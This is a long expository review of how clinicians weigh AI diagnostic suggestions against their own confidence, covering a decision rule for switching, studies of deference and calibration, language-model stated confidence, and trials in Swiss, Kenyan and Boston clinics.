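A clinician who disagrees with a tool can keep her own diagnosis or switch to the tool's. When only two diagnoses are possible, she will be right most often if she switches whenever the tool is more likely than she is to be right about the patient. By the earlier calculation, if the tool is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of hers, its disagreement divides her odds of being right by 4.

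If a calibrated doctor is 90% sure of her diagnosis, her odds therefore fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, or 69%, and she should keep it. A doctor who starts at 60% ends at 27% and should switch.

An overconfident doctor can follow the same rule and get the wrong answer. Suppose she is right only 65% of the time when she says she is 90% sure. She reasons like the first doctor, arrives at 69% and keeps her diagnosis, but its actual chance of being right is 32%. Switching would have raised her chance to 68%. The internists who diagnosed hard vignettes without a tool were much more overconfident than this.

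### The tool's accuracy on this patient

These percentages depend on the doctor's and the tool's errors being independent, but the rule does not. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 60 of 100 similar patients and the tool correctly diagnoses 80. The patients both diagnose correctly add equally to the two totals, so however much their errors overlap, there must be 20 more patients whom only the tool diagnoses correctly than patients whom only the doctor does.

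The rule depends on knowing how accurate the tool is for patients like this one. In the earlier example with easy and hard patients, the clinician was right for 95% of the easy ones and the tool for 98%. If they disagree about an easy patient, she should switch even if she was 95% confident, because her diagnosis now has only a 28% chance of being right. If she compared her 95% with the tool's overall accuracy of 80%, she would keep her diagnosis. With hard patients, she could make the opposite mistake. The tool is right for only 62% of them, so she should keep her diagnosis if she has good grounds for 70% confidence, but she would give it up if she assumed the tool was 80% accurate.

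A clinician may also have information that was not entered into the tool. If she left out a biopsy result, for example, the tool's usual accuracy overstates its accuracy for this patient, and overriding its suggestion may be sensible even when she is not very sure.

When many diagnoses are possible, the rule still picks the better of the two answers, but both may be wrong. Suppose the doctor is right 40% of the time and the tool 50%, and they never make the same mistake. When they disagree, the doctor is right 25% of the time, the tool 37.5%, and neither 37.5%. Switching to the tool's answer is better than keeping her own, but ordering another test may well be better than either.

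### When one mistake is worse than the other

Being right as often as possible is not always the aim. Removing a harmless mole leaves a scar, while leaving a melanoma can kill. A doctor who takes this into account should treat a possible disease whenever

chance of disease > harm of needless treatment / (harm of needless treatment + harm of a missed case)

If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as a needless removal, a clinician should remove any mole with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being melanoma. Suppose she is 90% sure that a mole is harmless, and a tool that is right 80% of the time calls it melanoma. The chance of melanoma is now 31%, so the mole is still probably harmless, but she should remove it because 31% is far above the threshold. She should leave it in place after that warning only if she was at least about 99% sure beforehand that it was harmless.

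Advice in the other direction should have less effect on what she does. If she thinks melanoma is 60% likely and the tool classifies the mole as harmless, the chance of melanoma falls to 27%, and she should still remove the mole. So when one error does more harm than the other, she has to decide what to do separately from whose diagnosis to believe.

### How clinicians respond to contrary advice

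Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), in *Do physicians value decision support?*, asked 52 dermatologists to rate 25 images of skin lesions for malignancy and recommend whether to remove each lesion. The dermatologists then saw a program's rating and recommendation and could revise their own. When the program's diagnosis differed from theirs, they changed their own 24% of the time. They were significantly less likely to follow the program when they were confident, and more experienced dermatologists were slightly less likely to change their diagnoses.

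Dreiseitl and Binder conclude that physicians are quite susceptible to such advice. The 24% figure doesn't show whether the physicians followed it too often, because that depends on whether they or the program were more accurate. If the program was more accurate, they may not have followed it often enough. Dreiseitl and Binder also found no difference between the dermatologists' willingness to follow advice to remove a lesion and advice to leave it, although the argument from unequal harms suggests there should be one. Perhaps the program's recommendations already allowed for those harms, in which case its advice to remove a lesion would have indicated only a modest suspicion.

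In a 2023 online experiment, Küper asked 103 physicians and medical students to estimate the probability of a diagnosis in tasks that invited common reasoning errors. Neither their confidence nor their medical experience significantly affected whether they changed their estimate after getting help. But the help consisted of information such as how common each disease is, rather than a competing diagnosis. A confident doctor can accept a new statistic without conceding that she was wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence against Dreiseitl and Binder's result.

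Neither experiment shows whether clinicians accept the right suggestions. Küper, Lodde and colleagues tested this in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), with 223 dermatologists in conditions close to those the rule assumes. The dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw a tool's answer and could move the slider. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the tool was about 80% accurate. They randomly chose which five lesions the tool got wrong, so its errors were not systematically related to the dermatologists' own.

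Without the tool, the dermatologists were right 64% of the time. Under the rule, they should have switched to the tool's answer whenever it disagreed with theirs, unless they had good grounds for more than 80% confidence about that lesion. Instead they moved the slider about a tenth of the way towards the tool's answer on average, and their accuracy rose by one percentage point. They ended up right in 10% of the cases where only the tool had been right, and in 86% of the cases where only they had been right.

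These dermatologists kept their right diagnoses 86% of the time when the tool was wrong, but they switched to the right diagnosis only 10% of the time when the tool was right and they were wrong. They resisted wrong advice because they resisted nearly all advice. Of the cases where only one of the two was right at first, the tool was right in 71%, yet the dermatologists finished with the right answer in only 32%. They gave up right diagnoses for wrong advice slightly more often (14%) than they took right advice, though the scoring may explain that. A slider near the middle counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who merely became undecided counted as having abandoned a right diagnosis.

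Trusting the tool didn't help dermatologists tell right advice from wrong either. Those who trusted it more accepted more of both. Küper and colleagues had expected confidence to weaken the influence of trust, but it did not. Their analysis does not show whether confident dermatologists switched less often, which is a separate question.

In an earlier experiment, Maron and colleagues (2020) found that 12 dermatologists switched to the AI's answer much more often but were not much better at judging when to switch. They switched in 46% of the cases where only the AI was right and 39% of those where only they were right. Their confidence fell when the AI disagreed with them, even when their own answer was correct. Becoming less confident is the right response to any disagreement, but it left them with little basis for choosing between the two answers.

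With a very accurate tool, accepting nearly every suggestion works well. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports 499 disagreements between clinicians and a program that read ear images. Clinicians accepted the program's diagnosis in 79% of these cases and were then right 96% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 32% of the time. Professors overrode it most often and were right in 11 of 26 such cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents. Experience seems to have improved the overrides, but most of the professors' overrides were still wrong.

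A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. This doesn't necessarily mean they were better at judging advice, because people who ignored all advice would show the same resistance. Among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, greater experience was associated with less trust in the tool and, through that lower trust, with more resistance to wrong advice and less use of correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), examiners looking for esophageal disease disregarded a correct suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A correct suggestion turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in about 8%.

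### Whether calibrated people gain more

Equally accurate doctors can gain very different amounts from the same tool. Doctors A and B from the earlier example are each right in six cases out of ten. A is always 60% confident, while B is 80% confident when she is right and 30% confident when she is wrong. Doctor C is also right in six cases out of ten but is always 90% confident. All three follow the switching rule and use a tool that is right 75% of the time and whose errors are independent of theirs.

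Clinician C never switches to the tool's answer, so C's accuracy stays at 60%. Clinician A always switches and rises to 75%. Clinician B keeps her six correct diagnoses out of ten and takes the tool's answer for the other four, which raises her accuracy to 90% on average. A therefore gains 15 percentage points over C through better calibration, and B gains another 15 over A through discrimination, the ability to tell her correct diagnoses from her incorrect ones.

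Andrew Caplin and colleagues tested the first of these advantages in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2026). As coauthor Martin describes the experiment, people recruited online estimated the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. The researchers measured each participant's accuracy and calibration on some photographs and the benefit from AI on others. Less accurate participants gained more from AI, and among participants of equal accuracy, those with a smaller gap between average confidence and accuracy gained more.

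In an analysis of chest X-rays published in November 2026, Martin examined whether the same holds for experts, using data on 227 radiologists and 8,500 radiologist-patient pairs. AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). That is about one more correct judgment in every 200, which is small in absolute terms but nearly as large as the average benefit of AI.

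The result weakens in several of Martin's checks:

| Analysis | Extra gain with better calibration (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| **Main analysis** | 0.49 | .03 |
| **Each radiologist given equal weight** | 0.50 | .05 |
| **Without the design that added AI at a second look** | 0.39 | .13 |
| **Only readings with the patient's history** | 0.26 | .24 |
| **Other radiologists' readings as the standard** | 0.67 | .001 |

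Every estimate is positive, so the checks don't contradict the main result, but several are compatible with no association. Calibration was also related to the benefit from AI only after Martin adjusted for accuracy. The coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration, so the two are hard to separate. Accurate radiologists had less to gain from AI and were also better calibrated, which hid any advantage of calibration until the adjustment.

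Lower confidence, rather than self-knowledge, may explain why better-calibrated radiologists gain more from advice. If two overconfident radiologists are equally accurate, the one with the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy is the less confident one. She may listen to advice more readily, whether or not she knows which of her readings are doubtful. That would still favour reducing overconfidence, but these are associations, and Martin warns that they do not show what would happen if someone changed a radiologist's calibration.

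### Citations as a signal

If a clinician's own confidence is an imperfect guide, she can look for signs that a suggestion is sound. Chanda and colleagues studied one such sign with CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answers with the cited passages, and rated whether each passage supported the answer. They then kept or changed their own answers. Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

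Physicians relied heavily on whether at least one citation seemed to support CORA. The counts below cover the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| **Only CORA right at first** | 121 | 50 |
| **Physician accepted the right advice** | 93 (77%) | 17 (34%) |
| **Only the physician right at first** | 23 | 25 |
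| **Physician resisted the wrong advice** | 8 (35%) | 23 (92%) |
| **Right in the end** | 70% | 53% |
| **Right if they had always followed CORA** | 84% | 67% |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the fall in resistance from 92% to 35%. A cited passage about the right disease or drug can make a wrong answer look well founded without supporting it, and 15 physicians' right answers were lost that way. This is a serious weakness, because one of the main reasons for showing citations is to encourage verification.

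But apparent support was also good evidence that CORA was right. On questions where most raters saw a supporting citation, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% on the others. Physicians who didn't know the answer had reason to follow the supported advice, which corrected 93 errors and caused those 15. By the switching rule, they deferred too little, since CORA was right in two thirds of these disagreements even without a supporting citation. Based on the counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so the physicians would have done about 5 points better by accepting every answer.

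These results don't show that clinicians should do that, because the questions came from examinations, where a physician can't examine the patient or order a test and all errors count equally. But the figures suggest that general warnings to distrust the tool would have made these physicians lose more right answers than they gained. It would be more useful to help them tell a passage that proves an answer from one that is only about the same subject.

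The 35% is also imprecise because it comes from 23 decisions, with a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The researchers did not vary the citations, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its sources more favorably. A trial that paired right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant or no citations could show how much the citations themselves persuade physicians.

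### The model's stated confidence

Deciding whether to accept or override a suggestion would be simpler if the tool showed how likely it was to be right about each patient. The clinician could then compare that probability with her confidence in her own diagnosis. She can ask a language model for such a probability, but it is useful only if it is well calibrated and tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

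Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties and had them rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer. The average binned calibration error ranged from 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7 for GPT-4o. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. The average error also varied by specialty. It was 4 points for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

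An error of six points is small, but it doesn't show that the confidence figure helps with individual patients. The models were right on about 85% to 91% of questions, so one that always reported about 90% confidence could have an equally small error and, like Doctor A, give no sign of which answers to reject. Boie and colleagues suggest that an error of 10 points means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten, but a model that reported 60% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have the same error.

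Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, compared confidence in right and wrong answers directly. They tested 12 models, all now old, on 1,965 questions. Four of them show the range:

| | Share right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 74% | 64% | 59% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 74% | 71% | 67% |
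| **GPT-4** | 66% | 85% | 83% |
| **Qwen2-7B** | 46% | 74% | 76% |

No model's average confidence was more than 6 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the averages and spread of the confidence scores imply an area under the ROC curve of about 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5. A doctor who saw "64%" for one patient and "59%" for another would therefore have little reason to trust one suggestion more than the other.

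Results from images are similar. In Dolphin and Knowles (2026), *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, three low- to mid-priced models diagnosed skin conditions from patients' own photographs and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model's confidence in its leading diagnosis averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 and varied very little between cases. These ratings were almost unrelated to how sure dermatologists had been about the same case, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.18. When Gemini 3 Flash gave a rating of 5, at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same condition 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini.

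Dermatologists often disagreed about these photographs, so an answer that differs from theirs is not always wrong. None of the three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, whose stated confidence may be more informative. A clinic that wants to rely on stated confidence would have to check both discrimination and calibration error for its own model and its own kind of patient.

A program's stated confidence can help clinicians judge a suggestion only if they use it. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, had seven clinicians without specialist knowledge of balance disorders judge a program's suggested diagnoses. The clinicians accepted 21 of the 26 suggestions with a stated confidence above 75% and 18 of the 26 with one below 30%. Ignoring the number did no harm in this study, because the researchers had made it unrelated to whether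 the suggestion was right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays became less accurate after seeing a heat map and recovered once they saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. Because the diagnosis and percentage appeared together, the diagnosis alone may explain the recovery.

### Asking physicians to judge the suggestion

Clinicians might choose better if they had to stop and ask whether the tool was right. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) reports a test of this idea with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 histories that real patients had entered on a tablet, along with the software's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. Half the lists contained the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had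 to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

Asking participants whether the list contained the right diagnosis did not help them diagnose. Those who had to answer were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that may be due to chance. Those who answered judged the lists correctly 61.5% of the time, which was too low to be useful. They said "yes" for 87% of the lists that contained the right diagnosis but also for 64% of those that did not, so a "yes" raised the chance that the diagnosis was there only from 50% to 58%.

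Sakamoto and colleagues found a strong association between judging a list correctly and diagnosing the patient correctly. The association is partly circular, because a physician who knows the diagnosis can see whether it is on the list. One who doesn't know it has little to go on, and being asked to judge the list gives her no new information. The traffic light in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial at least added the judgments of other models.

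### Committing to a diagnosis first

There is little evidence that making clinicians decide before they see the suggestion improves the final decision. In Küper's experiment with 103 physicians and students, forming an opinion first made no significant difference compared with receiving help immediately. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it somewhat more, though the groups were very small.

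In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people judged whether faces matched, then sometimes received advice and judged again. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made errors. But when they followed correct advice to change a wrong answer, they were no more confident than when they ended up wrong. A clinician who behaved like this might accept a correct diagnosis but still order tests the patient did not need. That is safer than being confident in a wrong diagnosis, but her confidence would not help her tell a correct change of mind from an error.

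### Explanations

Bussone and colleagues also varied how much explanation the program showed. Four clinicians saw all the facts that matched the suggested diagnosis, including the history and symptoms, while three saw only the matching examination results. The group with the fuller explanation accepted 12 of 13 right suggestions and 11 of 15 wrong ones. The other group accepted 9 of 12 right suggestions and 7 of 12 wrong ones. Clinicians correctly accepted or rejected 57% of suggestions with the fuller explanation and 58% with the shorter one.

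With only seven people, these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, the fuller explanation made clinicians more willing to accept suggestions in general, without making them better at judging which to accept. One clinician who saw it said, "I guess this thing knows more than me." A list of findings that fit a diagnosis is a poor test of it, because a plausible wrong diagnosis also fits many of the findings.

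Whether explanations help may depend on whether the reader can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with people solving puzzles. In one, 27 people tried to complete visual patterns, first alone, then with an AI's answer, then with an explanation of it. The answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, and the explanation didn't change it further. Their confidence stayed level after the answer but rose after the explanation. Much like Dreiseitl and Binder's dermatologists, participants were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer when they were more confident in their own. Each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds by about 42%.

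The other two experiments compared forms of support when the AI was right for 60% of the problems. On visual patterns, no kind of explanation or probability did significantly better than the bare answer. On verbal logic questions from a law school admission test, a language model's explanations worked well:

| Verbal logic questions | Answer only | Answer and model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI when it was right** | 62.5% | 89.2% |
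| **Found the right answer when the AI was wrong** | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| **Right overall** | 48.5% | 72.5% |

People accepted more right advice and resisted more wrong advice, which is what a good remedy should achieve. They also scored above the AI's own 60%. In a logic question, everything needed to check the argument is on the page, so a careful reader can find a false step. A visual pattern is harder to check against a paragraph of text.

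Diagnosis from written notes looks more like the verbal task, and reading a scan more like the visual one, but the comparison is limited because checking a claim about a disease takes medical knowledge that the explanation may omit or get wrong. Some claims, such as the age limit for juvenile arthritis in the student trial, are easy to check against the patient. Explanations built around such claims, including findings that count against the suggestion, seem the most promising to test with clinicians.

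### Improving the clinician's own calibration

The switching rule suggests another remedy: correcting the clinician's own confidence. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), which did not study clinicians, some participants first went through a procedure to calibrate their self-confidence. When they later disagreed with an AI, they followed the more confident of the two more often than the other participants did. Their final accuracy exceeded their initial accuracy and the AI's 75%, while the other group's never exceeded the AI's. The calibrated group was also more accurate before seeing any advice, so better choices between the two answers may explain only part of its advantage.

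Giving clinicians this kind of help is difficult. Neither the residents nor the interns in the feedback experiments described earlier clearly became better at judging their own confidence, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites other work in which feedback on outcomes failed. Feedback on a person's own calibration is more promising, but estimating the error to correct often takes 100 or more judgments. A radiologist can make that many in a few days, but a doctor who sees rare diseases may wait years to learn the outcomes of enough cases.

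In the same paper, people learned only from an AI's less well calibrated probabilities, which suggests a method that needs fewer resources. The 300 participants, all novices, judged whether white blood cells looked cancerous. They practised with the AI and then worked without it. The probabilities that helped were overly cautious, and people who had seen them made fewer extreme judgments afterwards. Their binned calibration error fell by about 4.6 points.

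Those cautious numbers would be a poor guide for a clinician deciding whether to switch. If a tool that is right 94% of the time reports 70% confidence, a doctor who is 80% sure will override it when she should accept. A display that teaches people to doubt themselves may therefore be the wrong one to show during patient care. Clinicians could see the cautious numbers when training on past cases and the accurate ones in the clinic, although the experiment gives no evidence that what novices learned from images of cells would carry over to experienced clinicians.

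## What has been observed in clinics

Most studies of diagnostic tools with real patients record what clinicians do, such as whether they open the tool or change their notes, but not how sure they are. In a few studies, clinicians also reported their confidence, and it was higher with advice in ordinary practice too. It is harder to tell whether the extra confidence was justified, because that requires a reliable later diagnosis for the same patients.

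### A trial in Swiss emergency departments

The DDX-BRO trial was a good opportunity to measure calibration in practice. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,204 adults who came to four emergency departments with abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness. Each department alternated, in random order, between usual care and periods in which residents used Isabel Pro, a program that lists possible diagnoses. In the Isabel Pro periods, residents took the history and examined the patient, then entered the findings into the program.

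The tool had no clear effect on diagnostic quality. Within 14 days, 18% of patients in both groups had at least one of four warning signs: death, unscheduled medical care, an unexpected transfer to intensive care or a change of diagnosis. The diagnosis changed for 7% of patients with the tool and 9% without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Residents discussed every patient with a consultant, who may have caught some of the errors the tool could have prevented.

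Residents consulted the tool for 519 of the 559 patients in the tool periods (93%), but nurses urged them to use it and reminded them at least twice if they did not. The rate therefore measures compliance with the study, not how often residents would have wanted help. Hautz and colleagues left the number and timing of queries for a separate paper.

The researchers planned to measure residents' confidence in their diagnoses. Under the trial's protocol, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, nurses would give residents an online questionnaire after each patient left. The protocol also lists "confidence calibration" among the outcomes. The main report contains no results on confidence or calibration, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

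Those answers would be worth publishing. Because the order of the periods was random, researchers could fairly compare residents' confidence with and without the tool, including their confidence in the 41 and 60 diagnoses that later changed. They could not isolate the suggestion's effect on a particular resident, because the resident answered only once, after seeing test results and hearing the consultant's opinion.

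The trial's other records are only weak evidence of residents' confidence. In both groups, about 79% of patients left with a single diagnosis and about 40% had a CT scan. These figures might have differed between the groups if the tool had made residents much more or less confident, but they could also have stayed the same if it reassured some residents and unsettled others.

### Unchanged notes in Kenya

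*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool based on GPT-4o in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Clinicians chose when to ask for advice by pressing a button in the patient record, and the model then read the notes and suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. They used the tool in 46.8% of 78,366 visits between July and September 2024. By September, use ranged from about 41% of visits at one clinic to 81% at another, so it probably depended on local habits as well as doubts about particular patients.

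A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits and compared the clinician's first note with the final one. In 917 visits (62%), the advice led to no change. This result describes only behaviour, which could reflect very different states of mind.

Suppose four clinicians each diagnose a cough as a viral infection, and a decision support tool suggests that three of them consider pneumonia. The first is 95% sure of her diagnosis because the lungs sound clear, and she dismisses the suggestion. The second is only 60% sure, but he has ten patients waiting and doesn't read it. The third reads it carefully and goes from 80% to 65% sure, but still thinks a virus is more likely. The tool agrees with the fourth, whose confidence rises from 70% to 90%. None of the four changes the note. The second clinician needs shorter advice or more time, while the third may have judged the advice correctly.

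Agweyu and colleagues report that in 362 of the 917 visits, the clinician did not follow advice that would have benefited the patient. They suspect that unjustified confidence limits the benefit of such tools, and cite the experiment that compared Google's system with clinicians in simulated consultations. But they did not measure confidence in the Kenyan clinics and acknowledge that they do not know what the clinicians were thinking. They also mention a possible cause other than overconfidence, which is that clinicians reported losing faith in the tool when its advice did not suit local conditions.

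The tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these (58%) reached the final record, 25 fully and 42 partly. Follow-up reviews found that no patient came to harm as a result. In roughly 22% of cases, clinicians used good advice to reduce a risk in their first note. Agweyu and colleagues compare the two rates and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

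The comparison may be unfair, because clinicians had to change their notes to benefit from a correction but could sometimes "follow" harmful advice by doing nothing. The researchers audited the recommendations that raised major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Some of the 67 may therefore have been clinicians' own mistakes that the tool failed to catch. In the laboratory, confidence sometimes held steady after wrong advice even as accuracy fell, but the Kenyan records can't show whether confidence changed, or how.

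High rates of agreement are just as hard to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, some may have adopted a diagnosis from it instead of reaching it independently. By the earlier calculation, only independent agreement would justify a large rise in confidence.

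### An AI interview before the appointment

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a system that gave clinicians suggestions without being asked. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, Google's conversational AI, up to five days before an urgent appointment. The clinician then received a summary and the transcript, which included a list of possible diagnoses.

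Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. In 16 of these surveys, they said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's output, so they are known to have read it for only 44 patients. Among those 44 cases, they found the output helpful in 75%, trusted its information in 64%, and thought in 57% that it had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit.

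These answers concern the tool and the visit, and Brodeur and colleagues report nothing about how sure clinicians were of their own diagnoses. A clinician whose behaviour "probably" changed might have asked one extra question or abandoned a correct diagnosis, and either could have made her more or less confident.

The researchers logged the probability AMIE gave its leading diagnosis, which tended to rise during the conversation whether or not the diagnosis was right. Clinicians did not see these probabilities, which would have been a poor guide to when to accept AMIE's suggestions.

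### Studies that asked about confidence

*Impact of digitally acquired peer diagnostic input on diagnostic confidence* (Khoong, Fontil and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest randomised evidence on confidence in ordinary outpatient care. The trial covered 509 real cases from 28 primary care clinicians. For each case, at least five outside doctors gave their opinions, and a website combined these into a ranked list of diagnoses. Clinicians saw the list for a randomly chosen half of the cases.

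Clinicians were moderately or very confident in 54% of cases with the list and 46% without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but was significant after adjustment for features of the clinicians and cases. Among cases where clinicians had described their uncertainty as high before seeing the list, the share with high confidence was 23% with the list and 9% without it. Among cases where uncertainty was low, the share was 64% with the list and 58% without it. Khoong and colleagues conclude that the advice mainly helped in uncertain cases, but the estimates of the two effects are too imprecise to show that they differ.

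They also suggest that greater confidence might reduce unnecessary testing. This would help only if the diagnoses were right, and the trial did not measure accuracy. The clinicians saw the advice a median of 12 days after the visit, by which time some would have had test results. A tool that gives advice during the visit might have a larger effect because the clinician knows less then, or a smaller one because she has less time to read.

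Researchers can check diagnoses more reliably in colonoscopy, because a pathologist can examine each polyp the doctor removes. In *Real-Time AI-Based Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps*, doctors judged small polyps during the procedure. They were highly confident in 74.2% of their assessments by eye and 92.6% of those with AI. They correctly recognised 88.4% of neoplastic polyps (those that are cancerous or may become so) by eye and 90.4% with AI.

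Confidence therefore rose much more than the ability to recognise these polyps. AI may have made the doctors overconfident, or they may have been too cautious before. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often their high-confidence assessments were right with and without AI, including those of harmless polyps.

*Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Dubois, Jalal and colleagues, 2026), another colonoscopy study, compared accepted and rejected AI diagnoses of 754 polyps with the pathology results. The "neoplastic" diagnoses that doctors accepted were right 89.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% of the accepted diagnoses of "hyperplastic", the label for a usually harmless polyp. The program's "hyperplastic" diagnoses could simply have been wrong more often, so the lower figure doesn't show that doctors were too ready to accept reassurance. The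 study recorded the doctors' decisions but not their confidence.

### Why calibration is hard to measure in practice

Pathology settles few diagnoses in general medicine. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it was to establish patients' later diagnoses in the DDX-BRO trial. About a quarter of the patients, 303 of 1,204, went home without documented follow-up care, and the researchers assumed that their diagnoses had not changed. They found a changed diagnosis in 8.4% of all patients, or about 11% of those with follow-up care. Many patients without follow-up care probably recovered, but patients can recover even if their diagnosis was wrong.

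Physicians disagree about whether a first diagnosis was wrong even when they know the later one. Two emergency physicians, after practising on 40 cases, reached only moderate agreement on another 100 (a kappa of 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The error rate also depends on the scoring rule. In 98 cases, the later diagnosis was a more precise version of the first, and the researchers did not count these as errors. Counting them would have roughly doubled the error rate, to 16.5%. Residents who were 90% sure on average would look slightly underconfident if these cases were not counted as errors, and overconfident by more than 6 percentage points if they were.

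Sometimes a clinician's diagnosis can be checked only against her own opinion. In the Boston study, a panel established the final diagnosis from patients' records eight weeks after the visit. For 35 of the 98 patients, no test or specialist had been involved, so the panel had only the clinician's presumptive diagnosis to use. In those cases the clinician could hardly be wrong, however sure or unsure she was.

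Confidence also affects whether an error is discovered. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of each of 100 diagnoses and is right about 80. Her confidence leads her to order a confirming test for only 20 of the patients, and the tests reveal 4 of her 20 mistakes. If nobody discovers the other 16, the records show 96 correct diagnoses, and she appears underconfident by 6 percentage points when she is actually overconfident by 10. The colitis doctor's mistake could go unrecorded in the same way, because she never sent the stool sample.

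Clinicians seldom write down how sure they are, and the wording of a diagnosis is a poor substitute for a number, as the London admission notes showed. Clinicians also choose when to consult a tool, which can distort comparisons. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure and 90% accurate on easy cases, but 80% sure and 60% accurate on hard ones. If she opens the tool only for the hard cases, and it changes neither her confidence nor her accuracy, a comparison of visits with and without the tool will still make it look as though the tool caused 20 points of overconfidence.

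### The smallest useful addition

The Kenyan evaluation had the clinician's first note, the tool's reply and the final note. To measure calibration, a system like this would also need to ask the clinician for her leading diagnosis and how likely it is to be right, once before the suggestion appears and again after she reads it. It would then need to link her answers to follow-up. The answers would distinguish between the four clinicians whose notes didn't change, and would show whether agreement with the tool had made anyone more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

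Clinicians need not state their confidence as a precise percentage. In a pilot for Khoong and colleagues' trial, clinicians said they could distinguish only four levels of confidence. A system could offer four ranges, such as "below 50%" and "above 90%", and still compare the chosen range with the share of diagnoses that prove right.

The system should ask the first question in a random sample of all visits, including visits where the clinician then decides not to open the tool. That would show whether clinicians consult it for the patients they are likely to misdiagnose. Staff would also have to follow up every patient in the sample at a fixed time, as the Swiss nurses tried to do, so that errors are equally likely to be found whether the clinician was confident or hesitant.

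Software can reduce the work of comparing diagnoses. Marcin and colleagues tested a method that counts the steps between the codes for a patient's first and later diagnoses in the International Classification of Diseases, which is arranged like a family tree. At its most sensitive setting, the method flagged 263 of the 1,204 patients for review, including all 101 whose diagnosis had changed.

If the Kenyan clinics asked the first question in one visit in 20, they would collect about 3,900 answers in three months. Clinicians use the tool in about half of visits, so roughly 1,800 of these would also have an answer to the second question. If a tenth of the first diagnoses were wrong, there would be about 180 errors with confidence recorded before and after the suggestion, which is probably enough to detect an average change of 5 points. Following up 3,900 patients would take the most work, since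 the Swiss trial took a year to enrol 1,200.

As in the experiments, a study would need a comparison group to separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of a second look. In a random sample of visits where a short delay is safe, the system could withhold the suggestion until the clinician had reconsidered the case and given a second rating.
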